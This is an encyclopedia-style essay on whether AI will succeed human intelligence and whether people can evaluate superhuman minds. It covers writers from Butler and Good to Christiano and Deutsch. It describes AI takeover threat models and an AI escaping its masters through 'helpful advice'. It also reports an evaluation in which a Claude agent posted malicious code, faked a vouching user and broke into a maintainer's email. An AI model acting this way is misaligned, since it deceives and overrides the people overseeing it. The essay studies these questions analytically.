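# Artificial intelligence as a successor to human intelligence, and whether people can evaluate machine minds

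## What "successor", "self-improvement" and "evaluation" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing programs, proving theorems or planning a journey. Some writers expect AI to succeed human intelligence as the main source of discovery and decision on Earth. This thesis usually combines four claims: machines will surpass the best human minds; they will then improve themselves, or build better machines, with little help from people; their thinking will take forms that human reason cannot follow; and people will be unable to predict, check or correct what the machines do. Any of these claims could be true without the rest. For example, a machine could surpass every living mathematician and still write proofs that a student can check line by line.

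### Early statements of the idea

The thesis is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 Butler, who later became a novelist, sent a New Zealand newspaper a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. He treated the lever, the wedge and the screw as the earliest forms of mechanical life. He observed that machinery had since developed far faster than animals or plants, and that machines were gaining the power to regulate themselves. He concluded that we "are ourselves creating our own successors", a line quoted in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution.

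Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, mentioned Butler when he discussed the subject in 1951. Turing reasoned that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes his conclusion that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

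Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described a self-improving checkers program in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The program reviewed its past games and changed how much weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener therefore rejected the popular view that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that a fast machine may finish its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing, so that human criticism stays "ineffective until long after it is relevant". For example, a bottle factory that is faster than its owner but no cleverer could, if set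 to maximum output, bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Turing, supplied a mechanism. He had described it by 1959, according to Muehlhauser, and he published the standard version in 1965 in a paper titled *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine, by his definition, can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, and from this Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's examination of the argument, spelled out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

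1. A machine more intelligent than any human is better than any human at designing machines.
2. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans can design.
3. Humans designed this first machine, so it is itself no better than the best that humans can design. It follows that it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
4. The second machine is a better designer than the first, which made it, so it too can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same holds for the third, and so on.
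5. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

Chalmers points to two assumptions. One is that intelligence is a single thing that comes in degrees, so that comparing a machine with a person makes sense. The other is that nothing stops the machines or their makers from using their abilities. He calls the possible obstacles "defeaters", including disasters, lack of inclination and deliberate prevention. The steps also don't specify how large each gain is or how long it takes, so intelligence could rise at every step without an intelligence explosion.

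Good called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later retellings often drop that condition, along with his view of how far people would understand such machines. He wrote in the paper's abstract that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that a theory of the human brain would explain part of its behaviour. Other machines would design the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" On this account, people stop understanding the machines in the second generation. Good also wrongly expected the first machine by 2000.

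### The main terms

*Superintelligence*, the current word for what Good described, means a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. Chalmers requires it to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. For his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour. This lets him leave aside whether such a machine would be conscious, and its effects on the world would be large either way.

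A *successor* is a mind that takes over the leading role that human intelligence now has. Superintelligence does not guarantee succession, since people might keep a superintelligent machine as an adviser. Succession might also happen without superintelligence, if a very large number of machines, each about as clever as a good engineer, came to run most of the economy. Whether succession will happen is a separate question from whether it is desirable. Good believed that human survival depended on building his machine early. Wiener, considering much the same prospect, called the dominance of machines a catastrophe. AI companies also use "successor" for the next model in a product line, which need not change the position of human beings.

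*Singularity* is the loosest of these words. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam recounted a conversation in which his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, used it for a point in the acceleration of technology beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* spread the term, defined it chiefly by the arrival of superhuman minds. In most versions, it is a point after which minds beyond ours drive events and human forecasts fail. Chalmers also notes a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, gave the arithmetic for speed in 1996. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work their designers put in, and that the designers are programs running on these computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers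 then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. As Chalmers says, the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, though they may well allow speeds far beyond the human brain's.

Several company leaders announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) covered one such statement in July. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, made another in October. Clark's *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) bases the claim on AI beginning to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. That is good evidence of rapid change, but it does not show that human forecasts have stopped working, which is the harder part of the idea to establish.

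*Recursive self-improvement* is the modern name for Good's mechanism, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Yudkowsky, who used it to mean a gain in the capacity to improve, rather than a gain at a particular task. A chess program that becomes stronger by playing itself does not qualify, because it does not get better at designing chess programs. The term also does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a process spread across AI agents, human researchers, automatic graders and computing hardware, and warns that heavy use of AI in research does not by itself demonstrate recursive self-improvement. The improvements from one cycle have to raise the capacity for the next. Anthropic's *When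 AI builds itself*, an essay with figures up to May 2026, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops the next model fully autonomously, and states that "We are not there yet".

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted them by what the system improves and by who confirms that the change is an improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system gets better against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of software tests, while in the open-ended kind it also changes the standard. Nearly all the papers concern the bounded kind, and usually a program scores the results and people audit them. The survey could cover work inside leading companies only where they had published it. Both kinds of self-improvement depend on something that can tell better from worse, so asking whether AI can improve itself also means asking who, or what,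 can evaluate it.

### Four ways to evaluate a mind

Evaluation covers four tasks, and people do all of them in daily life.

- Predicting is working out beforehand what a system will do. A passenger in a taxi can predict that the driver will reach the station without being able to name the streets he will take.
- Understanding is knowing why it does it. A mechanic who traces a car's pull to the left to a sticking brake understands the fault, while an owner who simply steers a little to the right does not.
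- Checking is confirming that a particular output is right. Most people can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, including many who could not have solved it.
- Testing is finding out what a system can do and what it tends to do. A driving examiner watches a candidate for perhaps forty minutes and has to judge from that how he will drive for years. The candidate's skill shows fairly quickly. His habits are harder to establish, because he knows that the examiner is watching.

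People can fail at one of these tasks and still succeed at others. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone could explain how it worked, and in that time they learned a good deal about its effects on patients. The programmer who lost to the checkers machine could not foresee its moves, but he could confirm that each one was legal and count who had won. Success at one task does not guarantee success at another either. Someone who has checked a sudoku solution perfectly still does not know how its solver would cope with a crossword. The claim that people will be unable to evaluate a superintelligence is therefore four claims, and each needs its own evidence. Wiener's point about timing applies to all four, since a correct verdict is of little use if it comes too late.

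### How present models are made, and what they can do

The leading AI systems of 2026 are built around large language models, which are neural networks that use billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers train them in two main stages. In pretraining, the network reads an enormous amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Developers track progress by the *pretraining loss*, the average of −log *p* over text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct piece. Lower is better, and zero would mean perfect prediction. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. In the second stage, reinforcement learning,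 the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the patterns in successful attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that compares the answer with a known solution. Salvaggio (2026), in the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits grading by program with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers. Such grading also leads models to write more before they answer, and this text is called their *written reasoning*. Developers choose the data and the grader, but they do not write the resulting skills into the weights and cannot simply read them there. A model becomes an *agent* when developers connect it to tools and let it act, observe the result and act again.

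As of December 2026 such systems work at the frontier of several sciences. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Within the same week Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs, five hours apart, of VP ≠ VNP, a 47-year-old conjecture about the limits of efficient algebraic calculation. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists both results along with a more modest one, in which a historian used an OpenAI model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes. *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a physics preprint in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 problems. Models also work for much longer without help. In March 2024 Anthropic's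 models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later they could complete 12-hour tasks. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. Models had improved more slowly at choosing what to work on. Anthropic described large gaps in this ability in mid-2026, and Salvaggio cites an experiment from that summer in which agents, given research questions from papers not yet published, kept on with approaches that had plainly failed.

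### Three positions

There are three broad positions on the thesis. Supporters hold that machines will succeed human intelligence and outgrow people's ability to judge them. Defenders of human judgement accept that machines may become far more capable than people, but argue that people can still evaluate them with the help of proofs, track records and other machines. Sceptics expect AI to keep improving as a technology, perhaps quickly, without ever outgrowing its makers in the way the thesis describes. Scientific American quoted one sceptic, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, on Anthropic's essay: "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't."

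Supporters of the thesis and defenders of human judgement disagree about whether people can predict, at least in outline, what a more capable system will do, and whether they can check answers they could not have produced and follow the reasoning behind them. They also disagree about whether tests and human review can keep up once a system works for days on its own. The dispute with the sceptics is more about whether each self-improvement makes the next one come faster. If so, a system's successor may replace it before people finish evaluating it, even if their methods are sound. Otherwise, people will probably have time to study each generation of machines before the next one arrives.

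## The case that machines will succeed human intelligence and outgrow our judgement

Writers reach this view from robotics, computer science, science fiction and diplomacy. Some look forward to succession and others want to prevent it. None of them defends the whole thesis in one place, but together their texts support an argument with six premises:

1. Nothing holds machine capability at the human level.
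2. Researchers will work out how to build machines above that level, and no government or company is in a position to stop all the others.
3. Such machines will then do the work of improving machines, so their lead over people will grow.
4. Over time, resources and power go to the most intelligent agents around.
5. Some decisions of a mind far above ours will depend on reasoning that no person can follow, so any explanation a person can follow will leave out something that mattered.
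6. People who cannot follow a mind's reasoning cannot reliably predict its actions, check its answers or correct its mistakes.

Therefore machines will succeed human intelligence, and people will be unable to judge what they do.

Board games give the clearest evidence that capability does not stop at the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go is an easy case because the rules settle who has won and a program can play millions of games against itself. Abilities that nobody can score so easily may improve more slowly, but it is hard to see why they would stop at the human level.

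### Vinge's essay

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* lists four routes to superhuman minds. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or large networks of computers might do so together with their users. People might be joined to computers so closely that they would count as superhuman, and biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge based his timing on the steady growth of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that joining people to computers was probably easier than AI alone, since engineers could build on a brain that already works. The successors would then be enhanced people, whose judgement might grow along with their machines, although one of Vinge's reviewers warned that they would form "a rather sinister elite". So far AI has advanced much further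 than any enhancement of human brains.

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that forecasts fail. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge reasoned that machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals, and that developments people expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive within a century. Forecasters assume that minds roughly like their own will do the inventing, and they have little to extrapolate from once that assumption fails. Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had noticed this first. They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future".

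He still made some forecasts about what lay behind the wall. For example, he expected superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. If those forecasts have any value, his claim is better read as meaning that we can predict less detail beyond the wall, rather than nothing at all.

Vinge also distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind thinks as people do, only faster. To show how much speed alone can do, he asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with a narrow data link to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds the masters experienced. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. A strongly superhuman mind would think better as well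 as faster. It's hard to say what that would be like, but Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of experience, would arrive at any human insight.

Vinge argued in the essay that competition makes the process impossible to stop. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He applied the same reasoning to safety rules built into the machines. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and its makers would lose out to less scrupulous rivals. He allowed that the singularity might never happen, in which case he expected hardware growth to level off because people had failed to automate the design of increasingly complex chips.

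### Reasoning beyond human reason

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, took up the subject of AI after hearing a conference talk about a program that taught itself Go. His essay *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018) begins with the printing press, which helped reason replace faith as the main way of explaining the world. He feared that AI would reverse this by producing results that work but that nobody can explain, and wondered whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), the philosopher Yuk Hui described Kissinger's apparent message as technology superseding the philosophy it grew out of.

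In one of Kissinger's examples, a driverless car has to choose between killing a grandparent and killing a child. He imagined two truthful answers the car might give if asked for its reasons. It might say that it doesn't know, because it follows mathematical rather than human principles, or that we wouldn't understand, because its makers trained it to act and not to explain. These answers leave open which of two quite different things "beyond human reason" means.

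On the *weak reading*, a person could follow every step of the machine's reasoning, but nobody could survey the whole because it involves too many steps, or too many factors at once. On the *strong reading*, the reasoning is different in kind because it uses ideas that no human could grasp, even with unlimited time, notes and teachers.

The weak reading is clearly true of present systems. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce each piece of a word. A schoolchild could do any one of them, but doing them all at one per second, without sleep, would take more than 6,000 years.

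The strong reading is much harder to establish. Its defenders can accept the arithmetic and reply that a person could follow each multiplication without grasping the thought. Perhaps some machine ideas are as far beyond us as calculus is beyond Vinge's dog. But people, unlike dogs, can write down what they cannot hold in their heads, and can invent new concepts and teach them. Mathematicians now work every day with concepts that nobody had in 1600. Some ideas may still be permanently closed to us, and we might not recognize one if we met it, but so far the strong reading rests on analogy.

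Kissinger's own evidence mostly favours the weak reading. He asked whether the unprecedented moves of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, were beyond the human brain or could be learned by people who had seen them. Professionals have since adopted many of them. He also described what these machines do as "unprecedented memorization and computation", which is a difference of degree. His claim that AI sets its own objectives is less convincing, because by his own account a Go program has a single purpose, to win, and its programmers supplied it.

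Some supporters go further and speak of machines reasoning beyond human *logic*. This makes little sense for deduction, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on who draws it. A machine might have premises or concepts that people lack, but it would still be wrong if its conclusions did not follow from them.

### Why an explanation might not be both accurate and comprehensible

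In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to prove that the worry is justified. He makes two claims, which he distinguishes from his proof that people cannot predict such systems. The first, *unexplainability*, is a limit on what the machine can offer, because for certain decisions no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The second, *incomprehensibility*, is a limit on the listener, because for certain decisions no human can completely understand any explanation that is 100% accurate.

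His main example is a neural network that decides on mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A full explanation would list all hundred facts and every weight, but this would just be a copy of the network and wouldn't help anyone understand the decision. A shorter explanation could give only the one or two facts that counted most. This would be easy to understand, but it would omit the other 98 or so, and the network might have decided differently without them.

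Yampolskiy generalizes this with an argument from data compression, which runs as follows:

1. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the complete model and still keep everything relevant to the decision.
2. This makes explaining a form of lossless compression, meaning shortening a file so that someone can recover the original exactly.
3. There are 2ᴺ different strings of N binary digits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻¹ = 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones. At least one string of every length therefore has no shorter version of its own.
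4. A model and its data can be written as such a string, so some decisions have no shorter explanation that loses nothing.

A machine could avoid the problem by making only decisions it can explain. Yampolskiy objects that it would then sometimes pass over the best decision, and that doing so may itself be dangerous.

The counting in the third step is correct, and even conservative, since fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more. But the count covers all strings, most of which are random noise. A trained network is different because it has picked up regularities, which allow it to do well on new cases and also make a file compressible. The argument therefore shows that incompressible decisions are possible, but not how common they are among the decisions people care about.

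It also sets a very high standard of accuracy. Suppose the mortgage network approves anyone who scores 60, and an applicant with low income and large debts scores 30. If no combination of the other 98 facts could have lifted him above 45, his income and debts fully explain the refusal, though not the exact score. The same short explanation would not be enough for an applicant who scored 59. So the trade-off matters for close decisions that depend on many small factors, but it can be harmless in other cases.

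In further arguments for incomprehensibility, Yampolskiy holds that an explanation is ideally a proof that the decision was right. A chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves, but other proofs may be too long or too complex for any person to understand. He also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He argues that if decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this correspondence need not preserve what the decisions are about, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that a loan refusal will be among the decisions without an explanation.

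He makes a more important concession about the difference between the strong and weak readings. He compares people to simple computing devices that cannot handle problems that more powerful ones can, but then grants that people would belong to the same class as superintelligent machines "given infinite time", which is the weak reading. This matters most for his warning about deception. An advanced system could tailor a believable false explanation to each listener, and people who had grown used to accepting answers without reasons would not notice when the answers became wrong or manipulative.

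### The forecast of succession

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early forecast that machines would take over from humans. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, compared the development of machines with the evolution of animals. He wrote that industrial machinery without computers behaved about as flexibly as a single-celled organism, and that the best computer-controlled robots resembled simple invertebrates. He expected reptile-like machines within a decade or so and, over the next half century, robots that learn like mammals. According to Blackwell's synopsis, his book *Robot* predicts that robots will first put people out of work on a vast scale, that people will then live comfortably off a fully automated economy, and that robots will eventually supplant them. Platt (1995), in *Superhumanism*, reported that Moravec expected universal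 robots capable of complex work by 2010 and human-level intelligence by 2040. The universal robots did not arrive by 2010, and the systems that now prove theorems learned mostly from human text, without first acquiring an animal's skill at sensing and moving.

Moravec used evolution mainly as an analogy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied natural selection to AI directly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection occurs whenever individuals vary, pass on their traits, and have some traits that make them spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many variants, copy features of the successful ones and drop the rest. Suppose one company has a person approve every decision its AI agents make, while a rival lets its agents act without approval. If the rival's service is cheaper and seems good enough, the rival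 wins customers and other companies copy its approach. This can continue until machines run most things, even if nobody wants that outcome. Hendrycks also argued that selection would tend to favour selfish systems that gain influence and are hard to switch off.

This is a strong argument about the direction of selection pressure, but selection favours whatever the selectors reward. Dog breeders have selected for docility for thousands of years. Buyers and regulators could also select for docile AI, provided they can tell a docile system from one that only appears docile. Hendrycks's forecast therefore depends partly on whether people can evaluate AI systems reliably.

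Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to people whom AI has augmented. His argument has four steps: humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. Sutton also expects people to understand the intelligence they design, unlike parents, who produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. This is nearly the opposite of Yampolskiy's view, so a person can expect succession without expecting machine minds to be opaque. Patel replied that people would be handing great power, very fast, to entities they do not fully understand. His reply describes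 systems whose skills come from training more accurately than Sutton's expectation does.

The most prominent recent warnings came in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, except that the gap in intelligence could be much larger. He added that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Earlier that year, Goldberg (2026) quoted him on the danger of AI taking over "because it's a better form of intelligence".

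The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He first claimed that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). This is succession in the sense used here, but by force. Christiano put the chance at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, speaking for himself, he told Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance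 of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Christiano's reasons concern training, which rewards a model for scoring well. That is not quite the same as rewarding it for helping, and models are learning to game the grading. He described an evaluation of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and it broke into the maintainer's email. The system worked against the people who were meant to judge it, but people did reconstruct what it had done, so the case doesn't show that such a system can succeed for long.

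These probabilities are Christiano's personal judgements, and he did not derive them from a model. Such estimates vary a good deal. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as calling 10% a reasonable number to give governments for the chance of extinction within 20 years, but saying in April 2024 that he actually put the existential threat above 50%. Christiano's warning carries weight because he is not a lifelong pessimist. He had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

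### Whether succession would be good

Hinton and Christiano expect and dread something like succession, but Moravec welcomed it. He called intelligent machines the "children of our minds" and thought we should want them to outdistance us, as parents want for their children. But he also expected these children to "share our goals and values", and much of the comfort in his view depends on that. Hinton denied this in Toronto, when he said that being intelligent and wanting what we want are very different things. If Hinton is right, Moravec's approval does not extend to the machines people are likely to build.

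Sutton's approval depends less on shared values. In July 2023 he gave a talk titled *AI Succession* at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and in *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) he still urged people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He explained in the interview with Patel that he sees AI as part of a series of great stages in the universe, from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and now from living things that merely replicate to things that someone designs. He thinks we can choose whether to regard these designed things as our offspring or as strangers. He also considers humanity's record poor and distrusts the feeling that things should always go our way because we were here first.

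Patel accepted Sutton's four steps but disagreed with his attitude. He said that Nazis were human too, and nobody would calmly hand power to a future generation of them, so calling the machines our offspring gives us little reason to welcome them as successors. He also argued that a Russian tired of the tsar in the 1900s would have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. By that standard, a takeover of the kind Christiano describes would be wrong even if the machines were magnificent.

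A more basic objection is that greater intelligence does not confer a right to replace anyone. We don't think that a brilliant person may take a dull person's house, or that a clever nation may displace a less clever one, and the same applies to machines. *Why I am not a successionist*, an online essay, makes a related point about descent. Its writer values his children independently of their capacity to produce grandchildren, so a magnificent final generation would not make up for the loss of those in between. A defender of succession can answer that the quality of the machines' lives is what counts, and that their lives might be far better than ours. This answer requires showing that the machines have experiences at all, which intelligence alone does not establish. Even then, it would support creating such machines, but letting them replace us would need a separate argument.

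### Which premises the conclusion needs

The conclusion combines two claims that rest on different premises. Machines could take over the leading role while people understood every step, as a shopkeeper can understand how a supermarket is putting him out of business. People could also lose the ability to judge machines but keep formal power over them, signing whatever an adviser recommends.

The argument for succession assumes that nobody will stop the builders and that power goes to the most capable. The first assumption is less secure than Vinge and Sutton suppose. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, though Constantin notes that he did not say where anyone stands. The second assumption has everyday exceptions, since laws and contracts keep clever employees working for less clever owners. Whether laws could constrain machines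 depends on whether people would notice violations. Succession doesn't strictly require superintelligence, and self-improvement mainly affects how soon succession comes.

The claim that machines will outgrow our judgement assumes that they will be far more intelligent than we are, that we will be unable to follow their reasoning, and that we cannot evaluate what we cannot follow. Their reasoning need not be impossible to follow in principle, because a calculation that would take 6,000 years to survey is out of reach for any practical purpose. The claim also does not depend on machines being conscious or hostile, or on an intelligence explosion. Neither this claim nor the claim that machines will succeed human intelligence implies approval of that succession.

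The case depends most on the premise that people cannot evaluate a machine whose reasoning they cannot follow, yet supporters argue least for this premise. Yampolskiy concludes that evaluation becomes "much harder", not impossible. Kissinger mostly poses questions, and Hinton's five-year-old is an analogy. Most patients cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning, but they can find out how many of his earlier patients recovered. A supporter would answer that a superintelligence, unlike a surgeon, might be able to falsify every hospital's records and perform a thousand operations before anyone looks at the first.

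## The case that people can judge minds more capable than their own

Defenders of human judgement argue that people can evaluate a machine even if they cannot follow its reasoning. Some argue that people could eventually follow any reasoning, either because no kind of thought is beyond humans or because people could not recognize a wholly alien mind as a mind at all. Others accept that people will never follow an advanced machine's reasoning, but think they can still trust it once it has proved reliable, much as patients trust a surgeon. The view is strongest when it combines these arguments, because people then need to understand a machine only in outline and can rely on evidence about its performance for the details they cannot follow.

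### What a person could work out with pencil and paper

When Turing defined computation in 1936, he modeled it on a human clerk following a list of rules with pencil and paper. He also showed that a single machine could carry out any such list. A clerk with enough patience, paper and time can therefore carry out any computation that a computer can.

The physicist David Deutsch argued more broadly in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can explain anything that has an explanation. He was responding to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's reply, quoted in full in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, was that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.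 If we lack something that no tool could supply, then part of the world is not explicable, and Deutsch considered belief in such a realm no better than belief in Greek gods such as Persephone.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a program that can create new explanations as people do. The argument goes roughly as follows:

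1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other computer.
3. Human brains have such a set.
4. Human brains can therefore think anything that an AGI can, subject only to limits of speed and memory.
5. Technology can equalize speed and memory.

If this is right, people will never be to AGIs as insects are to people.

The fourth step has severe limits, however. At one operation a second, the clerk would need about 63,000 years to work out each piece of a word for a language model with a trillion weights, ten times as long as in the earlier example with 100 billion. An answer of 500 pieces, which is less than a page, would take him about 32 million years. A billion clerks who shared the work perfectly could produce the answer in under 12 days, but none of them would know why the calculation led to it.

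Philosophers often set aside the time a calculation would take by saying that a person could do it "in principle". In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher of science Humphreys (2009) objected to this habit, though he accepted it for some purposes, such as proving that a kind of knowledge is impossible even for an ideal thinker. But scientists who use computers are not ideal thinkers, and a weather model that takes a million years to run is useless for forecasting. People evaluating a machine's reasoning also have limited time. The clerk's calculation shows that no single operation in a language model is mysterious, which counts somewhat against the idea that machine reasoning differs from ours in kind. But it doesn't help someone who has only a few days to decide whether to act on a machine's advice.

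Unlimited time would not fully solve the problem either, because carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature in it without already having those concepts. Similarly, a participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, and so carry out any computational operation, without understanding why he was doing it. Others object that only a machine with unlimited memory is universal, and a brain's memory is finite. Deutsch's supporters reply that people can build more memory whenever they need it. External memory can store the steps, but a person still has to hold the main idea in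 his head.

Deutsch's best answer is that he never equated understanding with emulation. People understand water because they invented the concept of temperature, which let them ignore the molecules, and they could invent concepts that do the same for a machine's calculations. Scientists have found such concepts many times. But the argument then depends on people always being able to find the right concepts, which Turing's result does not prove. A short explanation can also omit something that matters, as in Yampolskiy's mortgage example.

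Even if Deutsch is right, his argument supports only understanding, one of the four tasks of evaluation. He is pessimistic about prediction, and held in the 2019 essay that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think without running it. He also thought that testing an AGI during its creation might be counterproductive or even immoral, as testing a child can be during its upbringing. He expected safety to come from giving AGIs full rights and membership of an open society. People might then live well with such minds, but they would be relying on good upbringing, which sometimes fails with human children too.

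### Whether a mind could be wholly unintelligible

Deutsch had another reason for expecting to understand AGIs. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that all thinkers create knowledge by guessing and then criticizing their guesses, so human concepts such as creativity and morality apply to all of them. The American philosopher Donald Davidson had reached a related conclusion by thinking about translation.

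Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, criticized the doctrine that people can organize experience with concepts so different that nobody can translate between them. He began with the case where translation fails completely. To treat sounds as speech, we have to credit the speaker with beliefs and intentions. But we can hardly credit anyone with a belief as specific as "perseverance keeps honour bright" unless we can translate their words. So anyone who believes in untranslatable languages needs some other way to recognize that something is a language.

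One suggestion is that a language organizes the world. Davidson replied that organizing a closet means arranging the things in it, so two languages that organize the same world must refer to many of the same things. Another suggestion is that a language fits the evidence. Davidson replied that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would be one that is largely true but untranslatable. He thought we cannot make sense of this idea, because our understanding of truth depends on translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement like this for every sentence: "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Its second half translates the German sentence, so we cannot write such a statement for a sentence that nobody can translate.

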